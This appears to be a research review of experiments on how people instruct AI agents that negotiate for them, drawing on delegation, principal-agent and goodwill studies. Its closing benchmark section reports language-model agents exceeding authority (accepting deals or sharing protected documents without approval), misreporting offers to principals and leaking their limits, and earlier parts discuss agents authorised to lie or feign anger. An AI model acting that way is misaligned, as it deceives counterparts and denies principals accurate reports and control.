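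Two of the follow-up experiments bear on whether people keep to their first instructions. Pacific Standard's *Will Autonomous Vehicles Make Us Better People?* reports that in one, people programming a car were still more cooperative than people driving one when participants could change their minds at any time. In the other, this difference persisted whether the other participants cooperated or competed. The researchers also found that past experience influenced how people programmed their cars. These findings are compatible if bad experiences make programmers and drivers less cooperative by similar amounts. Programmers would then still be more cooperative than drivers, but would ask for less cooperation than they did at first.

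Groups face a similar conflict in the collective-risk dilemma. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues, 2022) uses this game to study delegation. Six players each start with 40 units of money and can put 0, 2 or 4 into a shared account in each of ten rounds. If the group collects 120, everyone keeps what they have left. If it falls short, there is a 90% chance that everyone loses everything.

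Eight of the 12 groups who played for themselves reached the target, compared with 13 of the 15 groups whose members each picked one of five ready-made agents and 7 of the 8 whose members each set up their own agent. These samples are too small to show reliably whether agents helped. If agents made no difference, a gap this large in their favor would appear by chance about one time in six. The groups who played for themselves also came from an earlier experiment, so the researchers did not randomly assign people to play directly or through an agent.

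Even a reliable gain would not show that people wanted to be fair. A player who contributes half of their 40 keeps 20 if the group succeeds. If everyone contributes nothing, each player has a 10% chance of keeping 40, which is worth only 4 on average. A selfish person should therefore also want the group to succeed. *Delegation to autonomous agents promotes cooperation in collective-risk dilemmas* (Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the study, reports that most participants said they had been trying to help the group reach its target rather than to benefit themselves, but the two aims largely coincide in this game.

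Among the 48 participants who set up their own agents, 31% had them contribute a steady 2 per round, an equal share of the target. About 41% chose agents that gave more when the others gave little, and only 10% chose agents that gave more when the others gave generously. Few participants, then, asked for an agent that rewards good behavior and withholds money from people who don't contribute. Giving more when others give little makes sense if a shortfall ruins everyone, but in price bargaining, giving more to a stingy counterpart just means losing more.

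Participants in that study could not change their agents. In *Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision* (Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues, 2025), 460 participants played in groups of four with a target of 80 and a 50% risk of losing everything. The same groups then played a surprise second game, for which participants with agents could reprogram them.

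In this experiment, people whose groups had failed changed their agents to contribute more, and the difference from people in successful groups was large (t = 5.12, p far below 0.001). This counts against the idea that principals generally respond to a bad result by making their agents more selfish. They made this change even though members of groups with agents ended up with more unequal amounts than members of groups who played for themselves. Among people who played for themselves, failed groups contributed less in the second game than successful ones, but only seven such groups had failed, so that comparison is fragile.

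Reprogramming also reduced contributions where they had been excessive. When players could choose only 0, 2 or 4, groups with agents collected an average of about 92 in the first game, well above the target, and about 80 in the second. This looks more like people adjusting towards the target than becoming more generous. Agents also did not make groups more likely to reach the target. When players had five contribution levels to choose from, about half of the groups with agents reached it, compared with 91% of the groups who played for themselves.

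This is direct evidence of people adjusting agents after a loss. But the group had lost by collecting too little, so the obvious remedy was to contribute more, which could benefit every member. By contrast, a shop that gains 12 from a deal and leaves the supplier 28 can do better only by leaving the supplier less.

### Agents more demanding than their principals

Other experiments found that people bargain harder through agents. De Melo and colleagues cite one by Grosz and co-authors (2004), who used colored trails, a trading game that resembles a negotiation with alternating offers. People's agents made tougher demands than people did when they played for themselves. De Melo and colleagues also cite Elmalech, Sarne and Agmon, who found that programming an agent moved people's decisions closer to what game theory recommends for a rational player. Fernández Domingos and colleagues interpret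 both results as showing that people designed more selfish agents.

Part of this conflict comes from how researchers label the same behavior. In the fourth experiment in the table, participants sold mobile phones and bargained over price, warranty and financing. The scripted buyer never offered them more than about a fifth of the 760 points available. People acting through agents conceded an average of 80 points, while people acting directly conceded 266. De Melo and colleagues interpret the smaller concessions as concern for fairness, because the buyer's offers were unfair. But they also list Grosz's study, in which the agents were demanding, among those suggesting that people program agents to be less fair, and then cite it as a reason to expect their own result.

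A demand for 484 of 760 points could come from someone who wants equality or from someone who wants a lot of money. The participants didn't know the buyer's payoffs, so they could not have worked out an even split. Offers in the impunity game separate the two motives better, since a purely greedy proposer there would give nothing. The evidence that agents make people *give* more is therefore mostly the small increase in offers in the first experiment, averaged over the ultimatum and impunity games. There is stronger evidence that agents make people demand more, but either motive could explain it.

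The programming task may also have made people more demanding. To train their agents, participants responded to three example offers for each round, from a stingy, a moderate and a generous buyer, whose offers rose as high as 470 points. People who negotiated directly saw only the stingy buyer. The generous offers gave participants who trained agents more reason to think that holding out would bring a better deal, and their agents could not learn during the talks that the stingy buyer would hardly move. Participants in both groups earned nothing if they failed to agree, and the agents' firmness often led to that result.

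The remaining disagreement probably arises because programming makes people deliberate, and deliberation favors fairness only where a simple norm fits the problem. Someone looking for a consistent rule for dividing 20 tickets will quickly find the obvious fair one. In a trading game with several goods and no obvious fair answer, careful planning may instead lead people to work out what they can get. No experiment has tested this explanation by keeping the programming task the same and changing only how visible the fair division is. If this explanation is right, fair mandates should be more common when the bargaining is over the price of a bicycle with a well-known market value than when it is over a supply contract with a dozen negotiable terms.

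### From the wish to the words

In de Melo's first three experiments, an agent told to offer 8 tickets did so. A language model told to "be fair but don't get ripped off" has to interpret that in each exchange, so the person's wish can be lost before any bargaining starts.

In *Agentic Interactions* (2026), Imas, Lee and Misra set up an experimental market in which people wrote instructions for agents that bought or sold on their behalf, and compared the results with those of people negotiating directly in the same setting. They also matched each agent with different counterparts, which helps separate the effect of a person's instructions from the luck of facing an easy opponent.

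Results varied at least as much when agents bargained as when people negotiated directly, even though the agents were built on the same technology. Who had written an agent's instructions mattered as much as the information and code that the agents shared, and often more. The writer's personality and gender helped predict how well the agent did. The agents were never told anything about the people they represented, so the wording of the instructions evidently reflected something about the person who wrote them.

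The agents did not always reproduce how people bargain, though. Some relationships between people's characteristics and their results were the reverse of those in direct negotiation, so people with a certain trait might do relatively well in person but relatively badly through an agent. People may write differently from how they speak, or the model may respond to their phrasing in a way that a human counterpart would not.

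The researchers also found large differences in machine fluency, their term for the ability to instruct an agent to pursue what the principal wants. Fluency varied with the kind of person giving the instructions. They warn of a "specification hazard", the risk that a principal's written instructions don't match what they want. The risk is smaller with human brokers, who can often guess what a client meant or ask.

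These results show why a mandate is an unreliable record of what its author valued, although they are about how people's traits and skills affect economic outcomes and don't show how often a wish for fairness gets lost. Suppose the shop owner wants an even split and writes "get a reasonable deal". The agent takes "reasonable" to mean any price within the budget and settles at 88. The owner, annoyed, tells it to open lower and concede less, and the next price is 80. Anyone comparing the two mandates would conclude that the owner had become tougher after a loss, when the second mandate produced the even split the owner had wanted from the start.

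An owner may also care about fairness but never mention it, and the agent may then take as much as it can from every supplier. If that agent does well, the owner has no reason to look closely at how. The suppliers are treated as they would be if competition had weakened the owner's values, although the agent's mandate never included fairness. Telling these cases apart requires a record of what the owner wanted that is separate from the mandate, such as the owner's own choices among a few sample deals before the agent starts work.

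## Do people make their agents harsher after meeting a tough bargainer?

De Melo and colleagues recorded what people ask of an agent before it has bargained with anyone. A shop owner who has just lost money to a hard-bargaining supplier may ask for something different. Only one published experiment seems to have measured how people change their instructions to a negotiating agent after such an encounter. Mell, Lucas and Gratch reported it in *Welcome to the Real World* (2018), and Mell, Lucas and colleagues included it as the last of three studies in *The Effects of Experience on Deception in Human-Agent Negotiation* (2020).

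The 2018 and 2020 papers report the same experiment, not a replication, since their statistics on people's instructions are identical. However, the 2018 paper reports 290 people recruited and 225 kept, while the 2020 paper reports 235 and 190. The tests of how instructions changed fit a sample of 190 in both papers, so the results probably come from 190 people.

### Seventeen tactics, rated twice

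Mell and colleagues recruited people on Mechanical Turk and told them they had just bought software that could negotiate with other people for them. To program it, participants rated 17 tactics from 1 ("I would never authorize this") to 7 ("I would certainly authorize this"). The researchers call this list the Agent Negotiation Tactics Inventory. The table shows its five kinds of tactics, with the range of average ratings across the three studies in the 2020 paper. For the bargaining experiment, the table uses ratings from before the negotiation.

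| Kind of tactic | An example from the list | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Tough bargaining | Opening with a demand far above what the principal hopes to get | 4.96–5.23 |
| Withholding information | Hiding the principal's real bottom line | 5.09–5.19 |
| Positive emotion | Expressing sympathy with the other side's plight | 4.87–5.23 |
| Misrepresentation | Exaggerating how good the principal's alternatives are | 3.54–3.77 |
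| Negative emotion | Showing disgust at the other side's offers | 3.20–3.72 |

From the start, these people were on average fairly willing to let an agent bargain hard. One of the three items on tough bargaining was about whether the agent should maximize the principal's gains even at the other side's expense. Participants were more reluctant to authorize lies and shows of anger. The inventory has no item about an even split, so we can't tell from it how many participants wanted one.

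After rating the tactics, participants themselves bargained for ten minutes over how to divide 20 items with a counterpart they believed was another participant's agent. Each side knew what the items were worth to itself but not to the other, and high scores earned tickets in a lottery. The counterpart was in fact one of four scripted agents, assigned at random.

Agents with the two tough scripts opened by claiming nearly everything, made a moderate concession when the person objected, and then made much smaller ones. Agents with the two fair scripts built up a division gradually, considering what each side wanted most. Each strategy came in a nice and a nasty version. If a participant complained "Your offer sucks!", the nasty fair agent answered "Well, so does your face!" All four agents answered questions about their preferences honestly and never lied.

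The tough agents earned 36.56 points on average, compared with 32.09 for the fair ones. People who met a tough agent earned 24.73 points, about 18% fewer than the 30.06 earned by people who met a fair one. The two sides' combined total was nearly the same with tough and fair agents, so toughness mainly moved points from one side to the other. Rudeness made no detectable difference to anyone's score.

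Participants then filled in the inventory again.

### More lying, but no more tough bargaining

The table shows the average ratings before and after the negotiation. The p-values test whether ratings changed differently in the two groups.

| Tactics | People who met a tough agent | People who met a fair agent | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation | 3.63 → 4.09 | 3.96 → 3.84 | 0.03 |
| Negative emotion | 3.59 → 3.99 | 3.93 → 3.50 | 0.006 |
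| All deceptive tactics | 4.10 → 4.32 | 4.30 → 3.99 | 0.02 |

The last row combines misrepresentation, negative emotion and withholding information. Mell and colleagues count shows of anger or disappointment as deceptive because an agent can use them to make an offer seem worse than it is. The result for negative emotion is the most robust of the three. A p-value of 0.03 for one kind of tactic is only modest evidence when researchers test five kinds.

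Ratings for withholding information, by contrast, fell from 5.19 to 4.91 across the whole sample, whichever agent people had met. This is why the combined rise after tough agents is only 0.22, although the rise for lying is 0.46. The discussion in the 2020 paper lists withholding among the tactics whose ratings rose, but the 2018 figures contradict this.

Endorsement of tough bargaining did not change detectably in either group. People who had just faced an extreme opening demand did not become more willing to have their own agent open that way. They did become more willing to let it lie, although no agent had lied to them. Ratings for tough bargaining were already near 5 out of 7, which may partly explain the lack of change. The three items on tough bargaining are also less consistent with one another than the items in the other categories, so a real change would be harder to detect.

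In this experiment, a tough counterpart changed only people's willingness to deceive, which complicates the worry that principals who lose will make their agents tougher. Suppose the shop owner had written "open at 65 and be straight with them". The result suggests that after meeting a tough bargainer, the owner would keep the opening price but drop the instruction to be straight, so the agent might invent a rival's offer of 70. The owner might also let the agent act angry, but the shop could then lose deals, since the angry buyers in *Deal Me Maybe* rarely reached agreement.

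People do not seem to have made their agents harsher just to get back at someone who had beaten them, because the effect remained significant when Mell and colleagues controlled for the points each person had earned. But points are an imperfect measure of how badly people felt they had done. Participants didn't know what the items were worth to the other side, so someone with 25 points could not tell how the gains had been divided. Rudeness doesn't explain the change either, because nice and nasty agents had much the same effect on ratings. The remaining explanation is the way the tough agents made their offers.

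Mell and colleagues suggest that novices learned harder tactics from the tough agents, and that people repay toughness in kind. But people who were copying the agents should also have asked for more extreme opening demands, which they did not, and people who were retaliating would have been punishing future counterparts who had done nothing to them. Mell and colleagues suggest that a bad experience may also make people pessimistic about negotiation in general. Someone who now expects most counterparts to be ruthless may see lying as self-defence. The researchers did not ask participants why they had changed their ratings, so we can't tell from the experiment which explanation is right.

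### Did tough agents make people harsher, or did fair ones make them milder?

Mell and colleagues conclude that their participants "became more vicious, not less", but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that the two groups moved apart. The rise in deceptive tactics after tough agents was not significant on its own (p = 0.16), and its margin of error runs from a slight fall to a rise of half a point. The evidence is stronger that people who met a fair bargainer became less willing to deceive, since that fall was significant (p = 0.03).

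The experiment had no group that filled in the inventory twice without bargaining in between, so we can't tell how much ratings change on their own. Ratings for withholding information and for positive emotion fell whichever agent people had met, so something other than the counterpart's toughness was affecting the answers. If ratings tend to fall on a second attempt, the tough agents raised them by more than 0.22 and the fair agents lowered them by less than 0.31.

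People who went on to meet tough agents also started with a lower average rating for deceptive tactics (4.10) than the others (4.30). Differences that arise by chance tend to shrink when measured again, which by itself would have raised the lower average and lowered the higher one. The groups' changes differ by 0.53 points, and 0.20 of that is the gap at the start. The second ratings alone differ by 0.33, which is well within the range of chance given the published standard errors (p of about 0.15).

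Exclusions may also have skewed the comparison. The analysis covers 110 people who met a tough agent but only 80 who met a fair one, although each person was equally likely to get either. If exclusions had affected both groups equally, an imbalance this large would occur only about 3% of the time. Mell and colleagues attribute the imbalance to attention checks, but they also excluded people who ran out of time. The fair agents left most items undecided until late in the talks, so people facing them may have timed out more often. If so, the people who remained in the two groups may also have differed in patience or skill.

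I think the experiment is fair evidence that the counterpart a person meets affects what they authorize their agent to do next, but weak evidence that a tough counterpart makes them harsher than they were before.

The study also differs from the situation of an owner whose agent has lost a negotiation. Participants bargained in person, and their own agents had not yet dealt with anyone, so nobody had seen fair instructions fail. This could bias the result in either direction. Someone who spends ten minutes having offers refused may react more strongly than an owner who reads a price in a report. But an owner can blame the agent and its instructions, while participants could blame only themselves, so the owner may have more reason to make the instructions harsher.

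The outcome was a set of ratings, and it is easy to move a rating from 4 to 5. A person who would authorize exaggeration in general might still refuse to authorize a particular lie to a particular supplier. Jahan and Mell (2024), in *Unraveling the Tapestry of Deception and Personality*, give some reason to trust such questionnaires. They used the same negotiating platform, which can record when a person states false preferences or invents an alternative deal, and found that people's reports of their own truthfulness matched their behavior. But those people were describing what they had already done, which is easier than predicting what they would let an agent do.

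The scripted agents also predate negotiators built on language models. People and agents exchanged prewritten phrases, emotional displays and offers. A language-model agent can argue for an extreme demand and make it sound reasonable, so the person may not notice that they have met a tough bargainer.

### Experience and the use of an agent

If one tough negotiation can change what people authorize, years of negotiating might change it more. The other two studies in the 2020 paper looked at this with the same inventory, but their participants only imagined a negotiation.

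In the first, 741 people rated their own experience and then imagined bargaining over something important, such as a car, a home or the terms of a new business. More experienced people endorsed more deception, but experience explained less than 3% of the variation (r = 0.16).

Mell and colleagues also randomly assigned participants to expect either to program an agent or to negotiate for themselves. Those who expected to program an agent endorsed more deception, with an average of 4.17 compared with 3.86 (p = 0.001). The difference came mainly from novices, while experienced negotiators endorsed about as much deception either way.

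This seems to conflict with the fairer first instructions that de Melo and colleagues found. Mell and colleagues think the difference may come from how people gave their instructions. De Melo's participants had to specify a response to every possible offer, which may have kept them thinking about fairness, whereas people completing the inventory give general permissions, which are easier to rationalize. If so, the inventory may be the better guide to language-model agents, which people also usually instruct in general terms.

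The two results can also both be true, because someone can want an even split and be willing to bluff to get it. A shop owner who suspects that the supplier is exaggerating its costs may think that exaggerating a little in return is the only way to reach 80.

The second study, with 173 people, tested whether bad experiences explain why experienced negotiators accept more deception. Participants rated their past negotiations on scales such as nasty to nice and competitive to cooperative. The simple correlations did not support this explanation. People with more experience reported more pleasant negotiations (r = 0.51), yet they endorsed more deception (r = 0.31), and pleasantness was unrelated to deception (r = −0.05).

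People with worse memories of past negotiations tended to authorize more deception, but only when the researchers adjusted for how much experience people had (β = −0.29, p = 0.001). This fits the idea that tough treatment hardens people, but it could also be that people's bluffing makes their negotiations unpleasant. The difference between using an agent and negotiating directly was similar to that in the first study, but it was not significant in this smaller sample (4.00 compared with 3.74, p = 0.18).

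The simple correlations may matter more for firms than the adjusted one. They raise the possibility that people come to accept deception through ordinary negotiating, without a painful defeat. A purchasing manager with twenty successful years of negotiating may authorize more bluffing than a shop owner who has just lost badly for the first time.

### Retuning an agent built on a language model

As of October 2026, no published study appears to have measured whether people make a language-model agent's instructions harsher after seeing how it bargained. Project Deal ended after one round. Terrucha and colleagues let people reprogram their agents after a loss, but those agents followed simple rules and did not bargain with a counterpart.

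The MIT competition came closest. In *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025), 253 contestants practised by writing prompts for agents that bargained over a used lamp. They next entered an agent in a scenario they had not seen, the sale of a used table, and received feedback on its performance. They then had five days to refine their prompts for the prize round.

A few hundred people instructed a language-model agent, saw its results and changed its instructions. The researchers scored prompts for warmth to compare contestants with one another, but didn't compare each contestant's earlier and later prompts. If the organizers kept the preliminary entries, the same scoring method could show whether contestants whose agents did badly then wrote colder instructions. The answer might understate how much people harden their agents in business, because the contest's scoring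 favored pleasant agents.

In the competition, Vaccaro and colleagues found that warm agents reached agreement more often and, in negotiations over several issues, earned more points overall. But among negotiations that ended in a deal, warm agents earned fewer points than cold ones. A principal who looked only at completed deals could therefore wrongly conclude that a colder agent would do better.

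A principal who sees only completed deals would therefore conclude that warmth costs money and might remove it from the prompt, even though they would keep it if they also counted the failures. Firms could easily make this mistake, since a list of signed contracts doesn't include the suppliers who walked away. The shop owner in the website example might compare two agents, one that closes every deal with a gain of 18 and one that closes 70% of its deals with a gain of 22. The second looks better on the invoices, but its average gain is only 15.40 when failed deals are included.

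### Replacing the agent

An owner who is unhappy with an agent can also switch to another one, which may be morally easier than retuning it. Making an honest agent dishonest requires someone to write an instruction such as "exaggerate our alternatives", and the first ratings in the inventory show that many people hesitate to do that. An owner who switches only has to pick the agent that gets better prices, and never has to find out how it gets them.

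Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber (2010), in *Self-Interest through Delegation*, found a similar pattern with human agents. In three laboratory experiments, principals repeatedly either decided how much money to share with a recipient or hired someone to decide for them. Recipients got significantly less when hired agents decided, often close to nothing. Hamman and colleagues argue that people may delegate partly to avoid direct responsibility for selfish behavior.

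The experiments show that hiring someone else to decide can leave the other side with less, an effect that might not appear at all in a record of the principal's instructions. They don't show that competition drives people to selfish agents, because these principals were sharing money, not trying to recover from a loss to a tough bargainer.

For competition to work through replacement, people also have to choose the agent that earns them most, and they may not. In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) studied how people choose between forms of AI help. They put 243 people into groups of three to trade colored chips whose values differed between players. Each person played three games, with a different kind of help available in each. An Advisor suggested a move, which the person could accept or edit. A Coach commented on the move the person had planned. A Delegate made the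 move for the person, who could not veto it. All three used the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash, and people could always decline the help.

The researchers measured each group's gains as a share of the most it could have earned from trading. Groups without AI help had averaged 53.7%. The table compares the effect of each form of help with the share of people who said they would choose it if they played again.

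| Form of help | Would choose it again | Change in group's gains | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisor | 44% | +0.6 points | 0.888 |
| Coach | 15% | +2.6 points | 0.506 |
| Delegate | 19% | +8.4 points | 0.033 |
| None | 21% | | |

People therefore preferred the Advisor by more than two to one over the Delegate, the only form of help that seemed to raise their group's earnings. The Delegate's advantage is uncertain because its p-value rose to 0.10 after Zhu and colleagues corrected for making three comparisons. The groups without AI also came from an earlier study, so the researchers did not randomly assign people to have help or go without it.

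It is also unclear whether people who preferred the Advisor earned less themselves as a result. Access to the Delegate raised an individual's gains by only 2.8 points, which was not significant. In the Delegate games, people who made all their own proposals did slightly better on average than people who used the Delegate (21.8% of the possible gains compared with 20.1%). They may have been better traders, but they had no obvious reason to regret making their own proposals.

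Participants' comments suggest that many wanted to stay in charge. One liked the Advisor because "I still have full control". People edited 29% of the offers they had asked the Advisor to write. About half of those edits made the trade smaller, and 37% made it larger. Only 31% of people changed their own offer after hearing from the Coach.

Zhu and colleagues suggest that users were moving the AI's proposals back towards the cautious, even swaps people make when trading without help, and that such swaps help build trust. If so, human control would protect relationships that an agent would otherwise neglect. But the players were anonymous, and caution alone would explain the smaller trades equally well. A one-for-one chip swap also doesn't divide the surplus evenly when the chips are worth different amounts to the two sides.

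The participants may not have known which form of help earned them the most. By design, the instructions did not mention that the AI traded better than people, and each person saw only three games. They were in a similar position to the employees in Project Deal who did not notice that a weaker model had got them worse deals. A firm that tests several agents on the same purchases might choose differently.

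A wish for control could slow the move to tougher agents, because people who want to approve each offer may be reluctant to delegate to whichever agent has the best record. That control doesn't guarantee fairer offers, since owners can use it to make a proposal either softer or harsher. *Choose Your Agent* can't show whether people would soften or harden their offers after a loss. Nobody in it had to choose between a fair agent and a tough one, and the preferences it reports come from a survey question about future games, where the answer had no effect on how much money people received.

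## Why can price outweigh the relationship when an agent is adjusted?

An owner who keeps control of an agent will usually decide what to change from the records of the last few deals. Those records include the price as soon as a deal closes, but they may never include goodwill. A supplier who felt squeezed may finish the job politely and then decline to quote the next year, and nobody will connect the refusal with the earlier negotiation.

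### What a savings report leaves out

Suppose that in the website example, the shop gains supplier goodwill worth an extra 10 whenever its agent deals fairly. This would be true if next year's job again earned the shop 20 and fair treatment made the supplier 50 percentage points more likely to take it.

| Supplier's agent | Shop's agent | Gain from the price | Relationship value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
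| Tough | Fair | 12 | 10 | 22 |
| Tough | Tough | 16 | 0 | 16 |
| Fair | Fair | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Fair | Tough | 28 | 0 | 28 |

Fair dealing is now the better choice against either kind of supplier, but a savings report includes only the gain from the price. If an owner's agent has been dealing fairly with a tough supplier, the owner sees a gain of 12 in the report, while a tough agent would average 16. The owner switches to a tough agent, which raises the reported gain by 4 but leaves the owner 6 worse off overall. An owner who cared only about long-run profit would make the same mistake, so the mistake doesn't depend on how much the owner values fairness.

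Whether toughness is more profitable depends on the size of the relationship value. It is more profitable against a tough supplier when that value is below 4, and against a fair one when it is below 8. A value of 10 may also be too high for a supplier that bargains hard. If that supplier would again leave the shop only 12 next year, the same 50 percentage points are worth 6, and fair dealing is better by only 2. The supplier might even come back because the shop is easy to beat, rather than out of goodwill.

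### Rewarding the task that is easy to measure

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) work out a general version of this problem for human workers in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. They start from a dispute over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, but critics expected them to drill pupils for the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing, which the test did not measure.

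In the model, a worker divides effort between two tasks. The employer gets a noisy measure of effort on one task and no measure of the other, and pays a fixed wage plus a bonus for each unit of measured performance. The worker puts more effort into a task until the extra pay no longer makes up for the extra strain. If effort on one task makes effort on the other more tiring, a bonus for the measured task leads the worker to put less effort into the unmeasured one.

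The employer should therefore set the bonus with both tasks in mind. The numerator of Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula for the best bonus is

B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

B₁ is the value to the employer of a little more effort on the measured task, and B₂ is the same for the unmeasured task. The ratio C₁₂ / C₂₂, which comes from the worker's costs, is the amount of unmeasured effort that each extra unit of measured effort displaces. Suppose every extra hour of test practice displaces half an hour of teaching pupils to think. If an hour of that teaching is worth more than twice as much as an hour of test practice, the numerator is negative, and the school should pay no bonus for test scores.

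Holmstrom and Milgrom also give a starker example of a homeowner hiring a building contractor. The homeowner can measure whether the work finishes on time but can't measure courtesy, attention to detail or helpful advice, and the job is worthless without some of these. The contractor is content to work a certain number of hours without a bonus. On a fixed fee, the contractor doesn't mind how those hours are divided and will follow the homeowner's wishes. Any bonus for speed makes the contractor spend all the time on speed, which ruins the job. The best contract therefore pays a fixed fee, even if the contractor doesn't mind financial risk.

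The argument must be adapted for an AI agent, which doesn't get tired or work for a bonus. When the agent is retuned, the pressure comes from the principal's choice of which settings to keep. A principal who tries several mandates and keeps the one with the highest savings will favor whatever improves the price, including conduct that uses up goodwill, because the savings report doesn't show that loss. The scarce resource is the surplus rather than the agent's attention, since every unit left with the supplier reduces the savings.

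The original argument also applies inside a firm, to the person who adjusts the agent. A purchasing manager whose bonus depends on savings has a reason to tune the agent for price, even if the firm's directors want good relations with suppliers.

The result reverses when effort on one task makes the other easier, because C₁₂ is then negative and the best bonus is larger. Warmth may partly fit this case if the owner counts failed talks as well as completed deals, since warm agents in the MIT competition reached agreement more often. Tuning for price should then threaten the parts of fair dealing that cost money, such as leaving the supplier half the surplus, more than it threatens good manners.

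Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend giving easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another. That is difficult in a negotiation, where the same counteroffer sets the price and shapes the supplier's opinion of the shop. Employers can also weaken the reward for measured performance. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite research on electronics firms, which tended to use their own sales staff instead of independent representatives where they found individual sales hard to measure. They suggest that strong commissions would lead sales staff to neglect another part of their job, building customer goodwill. This is their own interpretation, since the research measured how hard sales were to track, not goodwill.

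### How much is goodwill worth?

Curhan and colleagues built a questionnaire, the Subjective Value Inventory, to measure how negotiators feel after a deal. It has 16 questions answered on a seven-point scale, four each on feelings about the terms, oneself, the process and the relationship. One asks whether the negotiation built a good foundation for a future relationship. The researchers chose the questions using answers from 141 students and checked the four-part grouping with another 272.

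They then tested whether the answers predicted how willing people were to work together again. At MIT, 104 business students bargained with randomly assigned partners over the sale of recycling equipment and filled in the inventory. Near the end of the course, they rated those partners as possible teammates for a graded exercise. Students who scored one standard deviation higher on the inventory rated their partner 0.42 standard deviations higher as a teammate. The points they had earned in the negotiation made no detectable difference (0.05 standard deviations).

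Points were also almost unrelated to how students felt about the relationship (r = 0.05), so a savings report on these negotiations would have shown almost nothing about who wanted to work together again. The inventory was not a precise guide either. The two sides' feelings and points together explained only 15% of the variation in teammate ratings, and being a good teammate is different from being a good customer.

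In this study, people's feelings predicted their own willingness to work together, so to predict the supplier's willingness, the shop would need the supplier's answers rather than its own. In their two-round experiment, Curhan and colleagues also found that good feelings after the first round predicted higher joint earnings in the second. If the feelings caused the higher earnings, goodwill can increase the total as well as shift money between the two sides.

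Curhan, Elfenbein and Kilduff (2009), in *Getting Off on the Right Foot*, surveyed employees who had negotiated their job offers. A year later, those who had felt better about the negotiation were more satisfied with their pay and their job, and less inclined to leave. The economic terms they had won had no apparent effect on any of these. Because this was a survey, the feelings may not have caused the later satisfaction. Someone who already likes an employer may enjoy both the negotiation and the job.

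Vanderbilt University's *On the Wrong Foot* describes a related study of pressure tactics in MBAs' job negotiations. High-pressure tactics made people feel that the process was unjust, and those who felt unjustly treated were more inclined to leave their jobs six months later. Only 31 people answered the later survey, which measured whether they intended to leave, not whether they did. But the study links a tough negotiator's conduct to harm that appears long after the terms are settled, which the owner with the savings report would miss.

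Some of the harm can come sooner, while the parties carry out the deal. Laboratory negotiations usually end at the agreement, so they rarely capture this. *Tactical anger in negotiation* (2022) reports an experiment in which two people bargained freely. Expressing anger generally reduced trust and made the parties carry out the deal less well, so angry negotiators ended up with less value. For the shop, the equivalent would be a supplier who agrees to a low price and then does the minimum, while the savings report still shows the low price.

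Curhan and William Becker ran two experiments on people who negotiate with one partner after another (MIT Sloan) and found that feeling good about one success could damage the next negotiation (MIT News). Curhan told Medical Xpress (2017) that the danger was hubris. A firm therefore shouldn't judge a negotiation by how pleased its own side feels. This isn't evidence that a supplier's goodwill is bad for the shop, since the harm comes from the negotiator's own pride and affects dealings with someone else. An AI agent that starts each negotiation afresh has no pride to carry over, although its owner might become overconfident after a run of good prices.

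These studies suggest that relationships have value, but none of them gives a figure for goodwill that could replace the 10 in the example. They also involved people bargaining with people. A supplier might blame the shop less for a tough offer from software, or might resent the offer more. If the supplier also uses an agent, the supplier may never read the exchange and may judge the shop only by the price. In that case a harsh tone would not reduce the supplier's goodwill, but taking most of the surplus still could.

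### Reading the price correctly

The price is a less reliable part of the record than it has seemed so far. A principal knows what was paid, but can't tell from that whether the deal was good. Curhan and colleagues point out that negotiators outside a classroom rarely learn the best terms the other side would have accepted, or what others would have achieved in their place. Even among their MIT students, points correlated only weakly with satisfaction with the terms (r = 0.25).

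The website example has the same problem. A price of 88 leaves the shop 12, which looks like a bad deal if the supplier's cost is 60. But if the cost is 76, the surplus is 24 and 88 splits it evenly. The owner doesn't know the cost and would see the same number in the report either way, so they might toughen an agent that had delivered the even split called for in its mandate.

A short trial of a tougher agent can also mislead its owner. In the example, two tough agents reach a deal only 80% of the time, but there is about a one in three chance that five negotiations in a row will succeed (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The owner would then see an average gain of 20 and no sign of the risk.

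Even when the price really is poor, the owner may blame the wrong setting. In Project Deal, people whose agents ran on a weaker model got worse prices without noticing. Suppose a shop's agent with a fair mandate earns 12 on a weak model and would earn 18 on a strong one. The owner tries a tough mandate on the weak model, sees the gain rise to 14 and concludes that fairness was costing money. But fair dealing also preserves a relationship worth 10, so the owner has settled for 14 when a fair mandate on the strong model would have been worth 28.

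In one negotiation that Liu published, an agent sought a credit from an internet provider, which had offered 140 dollars. The agent asked for 165, then threatened a formal complaint unless the credit was at least 145. The provider's scripted agent offered exactly 145, and they settled there. Despite its threatening tone, the customer's agent lost the whole surplus because it had revealed the least its owner would take. An owner who saw only the final figure might easily misread the loss and conclude that the agent had been too soft.

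Across the 17 language models that Liu tested, agents revealed the principal's limit in 2% to 80% of negotiations. A tougher mandate wouldn't necessarily stop this. When Liu added a checklist of duties to one model's prompt, its overall results didn't improve significantly. Another set of instructions reduced breaches, but the share of negotiations that ended in a deal fell from 59% to 26%.

If prices are so hard to interpret, principals should perhaps give them less weight when adjusting their agents. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model supports that conclusion for people, because a bonus should depend less on a noisy measure when the worker dislikes risk. With software, the reason for caution is that the principal may be reacting to luck or misdiagnosing the problem. But a principal can see a disappointing price and often can't see damaged goodwill, so a misleading price can influence the adjustment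 more than a real loss of goodwill that nobody recorded.

### What benchmarks score

Buyers who can't judge an agent from a few deals may rely on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. Liu's SovereignNegotiation-Bench is one of the more careful attempts to measure whether an agent serves its principal. Its 1,764 scenarios test the five duties of agency law separately. The table gives one measure for each duty, with the range across the 17 models.

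| Duty | What the benchmark counts | How often it happened |
|---|---|---|
| Loyalty | Agreeing to terms worse than the principal's limit | 1–26% |
| Obedience | Accepting a deal or sharing a protected document without the required approval | 2–23% |
| Confidentiality | Revealing the principal's limit | 2–80% |
| Candour | Asking the principal to approve an amount that the counterpart has not offered | 0–27% |
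| Diligence | Escalating when an institution refuses to move | 7–75% |

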